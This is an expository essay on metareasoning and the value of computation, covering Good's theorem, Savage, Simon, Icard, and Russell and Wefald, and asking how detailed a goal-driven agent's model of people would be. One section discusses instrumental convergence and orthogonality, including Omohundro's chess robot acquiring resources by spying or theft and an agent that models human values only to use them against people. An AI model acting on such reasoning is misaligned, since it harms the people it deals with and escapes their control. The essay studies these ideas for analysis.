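# How Much Modeling of People Is Worth Its Cost: Value of Computation and Metareasoning

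## The question and the ideas it needs

Metareasoning is deciding which computations to carry out and when to stop computing and act. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study it because thinking uses time, energy and equipment that could go to something else. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program.

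Most agents have to deal with people, who can pay them, obstruct them, sue them or shut them down. An agent that predicts people well will usually achieve more of its goal, so it has a reason to use a human model. A human model is whatever an agent uses to predict what people want, believe or will do. It can be as simple as the rule that buyers haggle or as detailed as a simulation of one person's train of thought, which takes far more computation. How detailed should an agent's human model be if the agent cares only about its own goal?

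### Selling a house

Suppose a woman is selling her house, and a couple has made a firm offer of $300,000. She can accept it or hold out for $320,000. If the couple are keen, they will pay the higher price. If they are lukewarm, they will walk away, and she will sell to somebody else for $290,000. She thinks the two cases are equally likely.

The standard way to compare her options is by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, judged by the agent's own goal. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where x₁ and x₂ are outcomes, p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities, and u gives the utility. If the seller cares only about money, and cares about each dollar equally, we can use dollar amounts as utilities. Accepting is then worth 300,000. Holding out is worth half of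 320,000 plus half of 290,000, which is 305,000, so she should hold out.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that utilities can be derived from preferences alone, so the agent need not feel utility or do sums in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out one version of their conditions. The agent can rank any two gambles, and her rankings do not go in circles. No gamble is infinitely better than another. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change their order. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

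Now suppose the seller can find out whether the couple are keen before she answers. If they are, she holds out and gets $320,000. If they are not, she takes the $300,000. She gets $310,000 on average, which is $5,000 more than she could expect if she chose without knowing. This $5,000 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before, not counting the cost of learning it. She should therefore pay an estate agent $2,000 to find out, but not $8,000, however accurate the answer would be.

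She needs to know very little about the couple to get her $5,000. Their religion, their taste in wallpaper and their opinions about their in-laws don't bear on whether she should hold out. A fact is decision-relevant if it can change which act the agent chooses, so a fact can be on the right topic without being decision-relevant. With these prices, holding out beats accepting whenever the chance that the couple are keen is above one third. Suppose some neighborhood gossip would move her estimate of that chance from 50 percent to either 40 or 60. She would be better informed about how keen they are, but she would hold out in both cases, so the gossip is worth nothing to her. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general point in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he says that information that will never affect any decision has zero value for the agent that holds it.

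### Her goal and theirs

The seller's picture of the couple will include beliefs about what they want, perhaps a garden or a school within walking distance. These beliefs can be wrong, and she will revise them if she sees the couple wince at the lawn. Her own wish for money is a different kind of mental state, and the couple's reaction to the lawn doesn't change it.

Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit", which *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) explains in passing. An agent revises its beliefs to fit the world, but acts on its desires to make the world fit them. An agent's goal is a desire in this sense, while the values it attributes to other people are beliefs about what they desire. It can therefore have a detailed and accurate account of what someone wants and give those wants no weight in its own choices, or even use the account against them. The seller in the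 example wants to know whether the couple love the house only to judge whether she can safely press them for another $20,000.

### The argument about capable machines

This distinction is important to an argument about artificial intelligence, and that argument is the main reason to ask how much computation it takes to model people.

Some things are useful for almost any goal. Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. More computing power, money and information would still be useful to it, and Omohundro expects it to seek them through trade, spying or theft. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. On the *Instrumental Convergence* page of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their book,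 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare this to driving, where people have different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

Bostrom counts information among the things agents will tend to want for this reason. Information about people seems especially useful. People own the money, run the power stations and write the laws, so an agent with almost any goal will do better if it knows what they value.

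Knowing what people value does not make an agent share their values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis. Many philosophers instead think that a sincere moral belief can motivate by itself. Bostrom replies that the thesis survives even if they are right. It would be enough that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced, or that an agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.

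The usual illustration is that people know natural selection shaped them to reproduce, but still use contraceptives. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?* makes the same comparison with sperm banks, pointing out that people who study evolution do not feel obliged to donate as often as they can. If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* gives the example of an agent that wants only titanium cubes. Such an agent could correctly predict that it would be glad to have human-style happiness once it had been changed to feel it, but it would decline the change because it would also predict fewer cubes.

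Both sides of the main dispute accept that a very capable machine would understand human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions should make MIRI's writers more hopeful, because people now had an explicit and legible way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Yudkowsky disagreed sharply, but Barnett never said that MIRI expected machines to find people incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, remembered the older view as holding that an AI could of course "read wikipedia and stare at some humans" to work out what it needed, and that the hard part was making it care.

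These exchanges leave out the cost of understanding what people value. The first half of the argument usually treats knowledge as free, and in that case it is supported by I. J. Good's proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it properly. When knowledge has a cost, the same reasoning gives a weaker result. The agent has reason to learn what people value up to the point where learning more would cost more than it is worth. That point depends on the goal, the situation and the cost of learning, and it could fall far short of a full understanding of human values.

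Bostrom recognizes this in general terms, saying that if knowledge takes time, effort, storage or processing, an agent might prefer to have less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain. He also allows that an agent might delete part of its own utility function, if storing and processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. If that can be a good reason to forget some of one's own values, it is surely a good reason not to work out every detail of someone else's. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* has a similar proviso. Its imagined machine always investigates a mysterious squawking noise, but investigates a discolored patch of ground only when doing so takes few resources.

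Omohundro comes closest to giving a rule. Under his resource balance principle, an agent should divide its resources so that a little more given to any use would add the same expected utility. He applies this to computation, hardware and memory. By the same principle, if another second of searching through moves would improve the chess robot's chances of winning more than another second of studying its opponent's habits, the robot has studied the opponent enough. Omohundro describes the drive to acquire information in the same essay, but he does not apply this limit to knowledge of people.

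### Bounded rationality

All of this assumes an agent that cannot think everything through, and no real agent can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Checking that 140 independent beliefs, fewer than most people have, are consistent with one another would mean going through about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

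The economist Herbert Simon made this predicament the starting point of a theory. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he criticized economic theory's "economic man", who knows his options, has a complete ranking of outcomes and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or can, perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. He wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have, and in 1957 he named it bounded rationality. As part of this approach, he treated an agent's own limits as part of the problem it has to solve. For example, an animal's running speed determines which escapes are open to it, and its thinking speed limits its options in much the same way.

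Simon also used a house sale. In his version, offers come in day by day, and each day the seller must set the lowest price she will accept. The best such price equals what she can expect to get by refusing today and choosing as well as possible from then on. To calculate it, she needs to know the probability of every possible offer on every future day. This requires a model of buyers as a group, which she will rarely have. Simon guessed that real sellers start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust until they get one they accept. They treat any outcome above some level as satisfactory and stop looking once they reach it. Simon tried the same approach on two chess positions, looking for a clearly good line instead of the best one, and cut some 10²⁴ possible continuations to fewer than a hundred.

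Simon noted that when gathering information takes resources, the decision has to include how much to gather. He did not think this made the problem ordinary optimization again, because the organism generally does not know how many resources the information would take. Other critics add that working out the best amount of thinking is another problem that itself requires thinking.

Icard responds to both objections by scoring the whole program an agent runs as V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where π is the program, U(π) is how well the agent does by running it, and C(π) is the resources it uses. The score is an outside observer's assessment, so the agent need not know it or try to maximize it. For some agents in some situations, the best-scoring program doesn't deliberate at all. This seems right but incomplete. A theorist can use the score to determine which of two agents has the better model of people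 for its purposes, but the account leaves open how an agent would find that out for itself.

Icard also points out that people use "bounded rationality" in two ways, for the study of how far humans fall short of an ideal and for a separate standard that takes limits into account. Working out how much modeling is worthwhile requires the second. By that standard, an agent that ignores most of what it could know about people may not be making a mistake.

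### What a human model costs

"The cost of modeling people" runs together three expenses that behave quite differently.

Modeling people starts with gathering data, so somebody has to watch them, question them or read what they have written. The house seller might spend an afternoon reading the records of recent sales nearby. Some of this work has to be repeated, since people move, age and change their minds.

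Then the agent has to build the model by turning the data into something that yields predictions. This is similar to Omohundro's account of improvements in efficiency, which an agent spends resources on once and benefits from for as long as it lasts. The relevant figure is therefore the amortized cost, which is the cost of building the model divided over all the decisions in which the agent uses it. It wouldn't make sense for someone selling one house to spend $400,000 on a statistical model of local buyers, but a property firm that used the model in a thousand sales would pay $400 a sale, and a sale like the one above could return up to $5,000.

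The last cost comes from running the model for a particular decision. The seller has an offer from one couple and still has to work out what they will do if she refuses it. She can ask only whether couples like this usually come back with more, or she can try to predict the conversation they will have in the car, including what they will take her refusal to mean. Each step takes time. On Icard's account, that time is a cost even when no money is spent, because resources such as time, energy and memory can serve almost any purpose, and using them on one problem means giving up what they would have achieved on another.

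Soares's remark about Wikipedia applies to gathering the data for a model of human values and to most of the work of building it, but not to the computation needed to run it. A machine might have an excellent model stored and still have no good reason to consult it for a given decision, or have reason to consult only a rough version. Spread over a million decisions, the effort of building the model shrinks to almost nothing per decision, but the machine has to spend computation every time it consults the model.

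## Good's theorem and the cost of thinking it leaves out

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician, published his theorem in 1967 in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He was answering a question that Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer was criticizing the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. He imagined betting on a horse named Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given everything the bettor knows about the race. Both probabilities are correct on the logical view, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one that uses more evidence.

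Good's answer was that the bettor can expect to win more by using it. An agent that can make a free observation before choosing should never expect a worse result from making it, and should often expect a better one.

### The proof

We need to compare choosing at once with looking first and choosing afterwards. Call the possible acts A₁, A₂, … and the hypotheses about the world H₁, H₂, …, exactly one of which is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true, and let P(Hᵢ) be the agent's present probability for Hᵢ. An agent that chooses at once takes the act with the highest expected utility, so its prospects are worth

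maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ

where Σᵢ means "add up over all the hypotheses" and maxⱼ means "take the largest value any act gives".

Now suppose the agent can look first, and that the observation has possible results E₁, E₂, …, exactly one of which will occur. After result Eₖ, the agent replaces each P(Hᵢ) with P(Hᵢ | Eₖ), the probability of Hᵢ given that result, and takes whichever act is best by the new probabilities. It can't tell beforehand which result it will get, so it weights each one by its probability. Looking first is therefore worth

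Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ)uᵢⱼ

Multiplying every act's score by the same positive number leaves the best act the best, so we can move P(Eₖ) inside the maximum. There it combines with P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) to give P(Hᵢ & Eₖ), the probability that Hᵢ is true and Eₖ occurs. The value of looking first becomes

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k), where f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ & Eₖ)uᵢⱼ

Here f(j, k) is the part of act Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is Eₖ. Adding these parts over all the results gives the act's whole expected utility, so choosing at once is worth

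maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two values now differ only in the order of adding and maximizing, and a sum of maxima is never less than the maximum of the sums. After seeing any result, the agent can still choose the act that was best without looking, so the best act for that result must do at least as well. Adding over all the results shows that looking first is worth at least as much as choosing at once.

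For example, the house seller from earlier can accept $300,000, or hold out for an even chance of $320,000 or $290,000. Suppose an estate agent who is right four times out of five will tell her for free whether the couple are keen. The entries below are the values of f, in thousands of dollars.

| | He reports "keen" | He reports "lukewarm" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 150 | 150 | 300 |
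| Hold out | 157 | 148 | 305 |
| Best act for each report | 157 | 150 | 307 |

Without the report, she holds out and expects $305,000. With it, she holds out only if he reports "keen", and she expects $307,000. His opinion is worth $2,000 to her, compared with $5,000 for an answer certain to be right.

The gain is zero when a single act is best whatever the result. For the neighborhood gossip that could move her estimate only to 40 or 60 percent, holding out was best either way. It scores 154 after encouraging gossip and 151 after discouraging gossip, while accepting scores 150 in both cases, so the total stays at 305. If no single act is best after every result that might occur, the gain is strictly positive.

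This weakens the argument that a capable agent has reason to learn everything about human values. The theorem shows that free knowledge does no harm, but not that all of it is worth having. A perfectly rational agent won't learn a fact that wouldn't affect its decisions if learning it takes even a little time or effort.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows the gain on a graph, plotting the expected utility of each act as a straight line against a probability. For the house seller, that is the probability that the couple are keen. Accepting gives a flat line at $300,000. Holding out gives a line that climbs from $290,000 to $320,000 and crosses the flat one at a probability of one third. She always takes the better act, so her expected payoff follows the higher line, which bends where the two cross. Evidence will either raise or lower her estimate of 50 percent.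 If both possible new estimates are on the same side of the bend, as with the gossip, her expected payoff averages out to what it was before. If they are on opposite sides, as with the estate agent's 20 and 80 percent, the average is higher.

### Ramsey, Hosiasson and Savage

Others found much the same result before Good. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that Skyrms found in 1986. The Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. In Torsell's reconstruction, she compared a person making many bets with more and with less information about the events, and showed that the total expected gain is at least as high with more information.

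In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey (1990) reaches a stronger conclusion than Good's, that the gain must be positive unless the evidence is irrelevant to the proposition at stake. This is because his agent adjusts its acts continuously, and the best act changes whenever the probability does. The bent line in Skyrms's graph becomes a smooth curve, so any movement along it brings some gain. If the house seller could name any price to the dollar, and the couple's chance of refusing rose smoothly with the price, even the gossip would be worth something to her.

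A small piece of news might not be worth much. When payoffs vary smoothly with the agent's choices, the value of the news is roughly proportional to the square of how far it moves the estimate, so gossip that moves an estimate half as far is worth about a quarter as much. An agent that can fine-tune its dealings with people can nearly always use a more detailed model of them, but the improvements soon become very small, and its only reason to stop is the resources needed to gain more knowledge.

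*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the example of a man deciding how many pounds of grapes to buy, up to three. The grapes may be poor, fair or excellent. Going by their appearance, he should buy one pound, which has an expected utility of 1. He could first taste a few, or ask the woman beside him how they look to her. In Savage's figures, an observation of this kind raises his expected utility to about 1.26, so he should give up at most 0.26 for it. Observing the quality directly would raise his expected utility to 2.

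Savage subtracts the cost of each observation from its value, and the person should choose the observation with the greatest value after cost. The cost is usually money or trouble, but it can be negative, as when a cook tastes the broth. Savage doesn't subtract anything for the effort of working this out. The man buying grapes has four possible purchases and five possible results, so there are 1,024 ways to assign a purchase to each result. He doesn't have to compare them all, because he can find the best purchase for each result separately, but he still has to calculate twenty expected utilities.

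### What the proof takes for granted

Good's agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, moving from P(Hᵢ) to P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) when it learns Eₖ. Skyrms points out that it must also expect to revise them this way. His counterexample is a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conclude the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The agent must also expect to choose the best act afterwards, because a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst act would do better not to learn.

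Good's theorem also assumes that making the observation doesn't make the available options worse. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. People may also react to being studied. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, notes that a player in a game can be worse off with more information if the other players know that she has it. If the couple hear that the house seller has been asking about their finances, they may withdraw their offer.

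The theorem also depends on how the agent evaluates acts. It holds in Savage's decision theory, but Skyrms shows that it fails in Richard Jeffrey's, where an agent values an act partly for what the act is evidence of. In his example, Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. If she now offers you a free look inside and you follow Jeffrey's theory, you will presumably refuse, because you know that after looking you will take both boxes whatever you see, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

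An agent can satisfy all of these conditions and still have to spend effort on learning. Good himself made an exception for cost when he answered the objection that his proof seemed to justify gathering new evidence, whereas Ayer had asked about evidence the bettor already has. Good replied that we can treat our existing evidence as a record, and consulting the record as another observation. The theorem then justifies consulting it, "provided that the cost is negligible". An agent with an enormous store of facts about people can't assume the cost is negligible, because it has to find the facts that bear on its decision and then work out what they imply.

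### A remote digit of pi

In 1967, the same year as Good's note, Savage described a case that his own theory handles badly. A person has to risk money on a digit far along in the decimal expansion of π. To comply with the theory, he must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage's postulates require a person to act on all the logical implications of what he knows, and every digit follows from the definition of π.

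Subtracting the cost of observation doesn't help, because the bettor has nothing to observe and lacks only the inference. Suppose the digit is 7. In the theory, he already gives 7 a probability of 1 and every other digit a probability of 0. A machine that prints the digit therefore has only one possible result, so the sum over results in Good's proof has only one term, and looking first has exactly the same expected value as choosing at once. The theory thus gives a free printout of the digit a value of zero, even if the bettor has no idea what the digit is.

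Much of what an agent wants to know about people is like this. The house seller may have the couple's income, their savings and the bank's lending rules in front of her. These determine whether the couple can afford $320,000, but she still has to do the calculation. She may also be able to predict what they will say to each other in the car from facts she already has, but that would take much more thought.

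Good's solution was to let probabilities change through thinking alone, and he called these dynamic probabilities. Before computing, the bettor gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. Afterward, he gives one of them a probability of 1. The computation is now like an experiment with ten possible results, so it can have a value. If the prize is $10, a guess is worth $1 and a correct computation makes the bet worth $10, so he should be willing to spend up to $9 on the computation. Good distinguished type I rationality, the ordinary maximizing of expected utility, from type II rationality, which also counts the cost of thinking. If the computation costs $20, a bettor who guesses has type II rationality but not type I.

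The theorem also holds for dynamic probabilities. Skyrms assumes nothing about what makes the agent change its mind, which could be an experiment, a vague impression or just an idea. He requires only that the agent trust the process. Its present probability for any claim must equal the average of the probabilities it might end up with, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If the bettor expects that an hour's thought will on average leave him more confident in 7, he should be more confident in 7 now. When this condition holds, free thinking, like free observation, never lowers expected utility. An agent with unlimited free computation would therefore have no reason to stop short of a perfect human model, except where the extra detail could not change what it does.

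Dynamic probabilities do break the ordinary rules of probability, which give every provable statement a probability of 1. Icard separates two problems. One is how to describe the mind of a person who doesn't know everything that follows from what he knows. Other writers often credit the philosopher Ian Hacking's reply to Savage, in the same journal issue, with first suggesting that such a person takes logically impossible worlds into account, such as a world where our digit of π is a 4. The other problem is how much thinking is worth doing, and Icard argues that we can make progress on this without solving the first. This seems right, because we can judge whether the house seller should do her sum from how her choice might change and what the change would be worth, without a complete theory of her ignorance.

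### When calculating pays

Suppose a smaller bet depends on a question with two possible answers. The bettor wins $2.40 if he answers correctly and loses 80 cents if he answers incorrectly. He thinks the two answers are equally likely, so the bet is worth 80 cents to him if he guesses. He could instead calculate the right answer, which would make the bet worth $2.40 before the cost of calculating, but each step costs 25 cents.

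The gross value of the calculation is the improvement it makes, which is $2.40 minus 80 cents, or $1.60. If it takes n steps, its net value is $1.60 − $0.25n. Six steps cost $1.50 and leave him 10 cents better off than if he had guessed. Seven steps cost $1.75, so he should guess if the calculation takes seven steps or more.

The limit depends on the stakes and on how good his guess already is. If we double the stakes but keep the price per step, a calculation of up to twelve steps is worth paying for. If we keep the original stakes but he is already 90 percent sure of the answer, his guess is worth $2.08, so the gross value of the calculation falls to 32 cents and only a one-step calculation is worth paying for. Similarly, an agent whose crude model of people already gets most decisions right has much less to gain from a detailed one.

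This bettor's decision is easy, however, because he knows how many steps the calculation will take and that it will give him the right answer. A real agent often has to work out whether a calculation is likely to be worthwhile, and this also takes thought.

### Deciding whether to think

Savage had worried about this in 1954. He imagines offering a man a prize for correctly guessing which of two eggs is good. The man might pick one egg when the prize is a penny and the other when it is a dollar, because he wouldn't bother to think carefully for a penny. Savage avoids this problem by "deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing", although he admits that this is far from true in complicated situations. He says it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act the person has to decide on, but he suspects that any formal attempt to do so would end in "fruitless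 and endless regression".

Before he calculates, the bettor should decide whether calculating is worthwhile. To decide, he needs to estimate how many steps it will take. Making that estimate also takes effort, so he should first decide whether the estimate is worthwhile, and so on in an infinite regress. If every intelligent act requires an earlier intelligent decision, he never places his bet. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made essentially the same objection in 1949, about a hero who must reflect on how best to reflect before he can act.

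Hacking did not find the regress paradoxical. He thought we can count the cost of thinking about thinking at as many levels as we like, as long as we ignore the cost of the last one. In his example, a programmer decides to estimate a quantity by random sampling instead of calculating it exactly. The decision takes ten minutes with a pencil, while the computing takes hours. Practical people round their costs to the nearest percent or two, so "the cost of meta-thinking gets rounded off".

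This is a good answer for the programmer, but Icard objects that it gives us no way to tell when the cost is small enough to ignore. The bettor who pays 25 cents a step comes out only 10 cents ahead if his calculation takes six steps, so spending even one more step on deciding whether to calculate would cost him more than he gains. When two options are this close, deliberating can easily cost more than the small amount lost by choosing the wrong one.

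Economists met the same problem when modeling people for whom thinking takes time and effort. In 1991 Barton Lipman formally modeled the whole hierarchy, in which an agent must decide how to decide how to decide, and so on. He showed that under certain conditions we can describe the agent as choosing optimally, given how it sees its options at every level. This answers Savage's suspicion that a formal treatment could not work, but it shows how a theorist can represent an agent, not how the agent could end the regress.

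In a 1996 survey of bounded rationality, John Conlisk described the regress as a series of problems. Taking account of the cost of solving a problem P gives a larger problem, F(P), and taking account of the cost of solving that one gives F(F(P)). The larger problems are usually no easier than the ones they replace, so it makes little sense to look for a solution further along the series. Conlisk concluded that, in practice, the series has to stop at a rule people have learned or adapted to, instead of one they have worked out to be optimal. This explains how a real agent can begin to think, but it doesn't show whether the agent's rule is a good one.

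Icard's diagnosis is that the paradox comes from holding three claims that can't all be true:

1. In any situation where we have to choose, we can consult our theory of rational choice to decide what to do.
2. Consulting the theory is a way of deliberating.
3. In some situations, the theory recommends not deliberating at all.

Nobody would deny the second claim. The third is true of any theory that takes the cost of thinking seriously. Icard's example is a driver approaching a fork in the highway at top speed, who should simply pick a road. We therefore have to give up the first claim. An observer can work out afterwards that the driver was right not to think, and an engineer can build a machine that doesn't think in such cases, but the driver can't work this out at the time without doing the thinking that should be avoided.

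This is a convincing answer to the charge of paradox, but it leaves open how the agent should decide when to stop.

For that, Icard proposes a monitor that takes little computation, is always running, and only selects between thinking and acting. If it selects thinking, the agent may think about anything, including how best to think about its problem. The monitor runs again after each bout of thought. The agent never has to decide whether to run it, so the regress stops there. The monitor should be more like a reflex than a judgment, and respond to a few simple signs, such as the stakes and the time left. The house seller, for example, might have a habit of thinking harder about offers than about what color to paint the fence, without having to work out each time that offers deserve more thought.

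Such a rule is too simple to account for everything, so it will sometimes be wrong. Whether it is good enough depends on how much harm its mistakes do compared with the thinking it saves. Icard did not test the full monitor, but he simulated a simpler rule. His agents faced random decisions with utilities between 0 and 100. Before choosing, they could draw random samples from a model of their world, and each sample reduced their utility by 1.5 on average. Seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples, ranging from one to nine. An eighth used a short table to choose the number based on the current deduction per sample. It drew one sample when the deduction was high and up to fifteen when it was very low.

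Over 100,000 runs, the best of the fixed agents, which drew two or three samples, averaged 67.4, and the one that always drew nine averaged 61.1. The agent with the table averaged 68.5, even though Icard deducted as much for looking at the table as for an extra sample. It would still have done slightly better than the fixed agents if he had deducted 3 for each look, twice the average deduction for a sample.

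So a crude decision about how much to think can produce a net gain, although the gain here is only about one point. The simulation also left out the time Icard spent writing the agent's table. Spread over 100,000 decisions, the time needed to write a table might be tiny, but an agent with only one decision to make would have to count all of it. Icard also points out that rules like this work only for the kind of problem they fit. A table of how many samples to draw doesn't help an agent decide how long to think about what a couple will say in their car. An agent that faces many kinds of problem needs a separate rule for each, or a general way to estimate what a computation is worth before carrying it out.

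## The value of a computation

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general way to estimate a computation's value before carrying it out. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treated each step of a game program's search as a decision, just as a move on the board is. On this view, a computation is an act that changes nothing in the outside world except that time passes, but it can be worth doing because the agent may choose better afterward.

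The idea was about twenty years old by then. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits it to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who proposed it independently in 1968. Good wanted to use it to control search in chess programs.

### Two plans and a human model

Suppose an agent has to choose between two plans. Plan A is worth 100 if a group of people accept it and 20 if they object. Plan B is worth 70 whatever they do. The agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance they will object to plan A, so plan A's expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. If the agent acts now, it should choose plan A.

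With a perfect human model, the agent would know beforehand how people would react. It would choose plan A if they would accept and plan B if they would object, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91. The perfect model therefore adds 15.

A rougher model adds less. Suppose a model predicts the reaction correctly with probability q, and is equally reliable whether people are going to accept or object. An agent that always follows the model's prediction can expect

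0.7[100q + 70(1 − q)] + 0.3[70q + 20(1 − q)] = 55 + 36q

which is 36q − 21 more than the 76 it could have had without the model. When this number is negative, the agent does better to ignore the model and choose plan A, so the model adds max(0, 36q − 21). That comes to 7.8 for a model that is right 80 percent of the time.

Now suppose the 80 percent model costs 3 to build and run, and the perfect model costs 12.

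| Human model | Gross value | Cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 80 percent of the time | 7.8 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Perfect | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The agent should use the coarse model. The perfect model would be better than no model, but going from 80 percent to perfect accuracy raises the payoff by only 7.2 while raising the cost by 9.

Russell and Wefald's formula makes the same comparison for any computation S:

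V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

Here α is the act the agent would choose now, and α_S is the act it would choose after carrying out the computation S. U is the utility of an act, and E is the expected value. |S| is how long the computation takes, and TC is the cost of that time. The gross value of the computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice. The value of computation, V(S), is the gross value minus the cost of time.

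The agent has to judge both plans by what it will believe after the computation. The 80 percent model predicts an objection 38 percent of the time. When it does, the chance of an objection is 63 percent and plan A is worth only 49.5, so the agent switches to plan B and expects 70. This is less than the 76 it expected at the start, but the computation still helps, because without it the agent would have gone ahead with a plan worth 49.5. The improvement is 20.5 and occurs 38 percent of the time, so the expected improvement is 7.8, as before.

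*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarizes the derivation from Russell and Wefald's *Do the Right Thing*. Russell and Wefald assume that delay lowers the value of every act by the same amount, so that they can use a single penalty for time. This is often reasonable, but it would be wrong for a house seller whose buyers will withdraw their offer at noon. If she thinks until one o'clock, she can no longer accept that offer, but she can still wait for another buyer.

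If an agent knew V(S) for every available computation, metareasoning would be easy. The agent would carry out the computation with the highest value, work out the values again, and repeat until no computation had a positive value. Then it would take the act that looked best.

### Looking one step ahead

The value of a computation is hard to calculate because a single computation rarely determines the agent's choice by itself. Its value depends on what the agent would compute next, which depends on the result of the current one. To get the exact value, the agent would have to consider every way its thinking might continue, work out which act it would choose in each case, and weight each case by its probability.

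Russell and Wefald used two simplifications to avoid this. Under their meta-greedy assumption, the agent compares single steps of computation instead of whole sequences. Under their single-step assumption, it values each step as if it would act immediately afterward. Later writers usually use the term "meta-greedy policy" for a rule that combines the two.

The value of one step is then fairly easy to write down. Suppose a game program's best move so far has an estimated value of v, and it is considering looking further into a rival move. If p(x) is the probability density for the rival's new estimated value x, the expected benefit is

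∫ p(x)(x − v) dx, taken over all x greater than v

New estimates below v add nothing to the step's value, because the program would still play the move it already prefers. If no possible result could raise the rival move's estimate above v, the step has no value and the program can skip it. This is the same test of decision-relevance, and a program can run it thousands of times in a game.

Russell and Wefald tested the method on the board game Othello against a program using alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. Both programs used the same formula to judge positions. Russell and Wefald's program won soundly while examining significantly fewer positions.

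*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), written around 1990, gives figures for an improved version of the program. The new version could generate replies to a position one at a time and stop when another reply wasn't worth the time, whereas the original had to generate them all at once.

| Alpha-beta opponent | Games won by Russell's program | Games won by opponent | Positions examined by Russell's program | Positions examined by opponent |
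|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 2 moves ahead | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Looks 6 moves ahead | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Russell's program examined about one sixtieth as many positions as the stronger opponent it played. Eight games are too few to show that it was the better player, but the difference in positions is too large to be luck. But counting positions understates the program's computation, because it leaves out the work of deciding which positions to examine. Russell admits that his formula is hard to evaluate during a game, and his program used approximations and tables he had prepared in advance.

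### When the patient can't wait

Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Stanford developed a similar theory for medical decisions. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator at once. If she is only in mild distress, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. The doctor should use the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. A computer can calculate that probability from her signs and a network of 37 medical variables, but the calculation takes time.

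They define the expected value of computation as the change in expected utility from computing for a further time t:

EVC(t) = Σ P(b) max u(D, b, t) − max u(D, b₀)

Here b₀ is the computer's current probability that she is in respiratory failure, b is a probability it might reach after computing for time t, and P(b) is the probability that it reaches b. Each maximum is over the possible treatments D. The computer should continue while this value is positive for some t, and otherwise make its recommendation.

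Horvitz and colleagues include the harm from delay in the utility function instead of subtracting a separate penalty for time. They assume that waiting harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure, so they can't apply the same penalty to every second regardless of her condition. The threshold also changes over time, because a ventilator helps less the later it comes.

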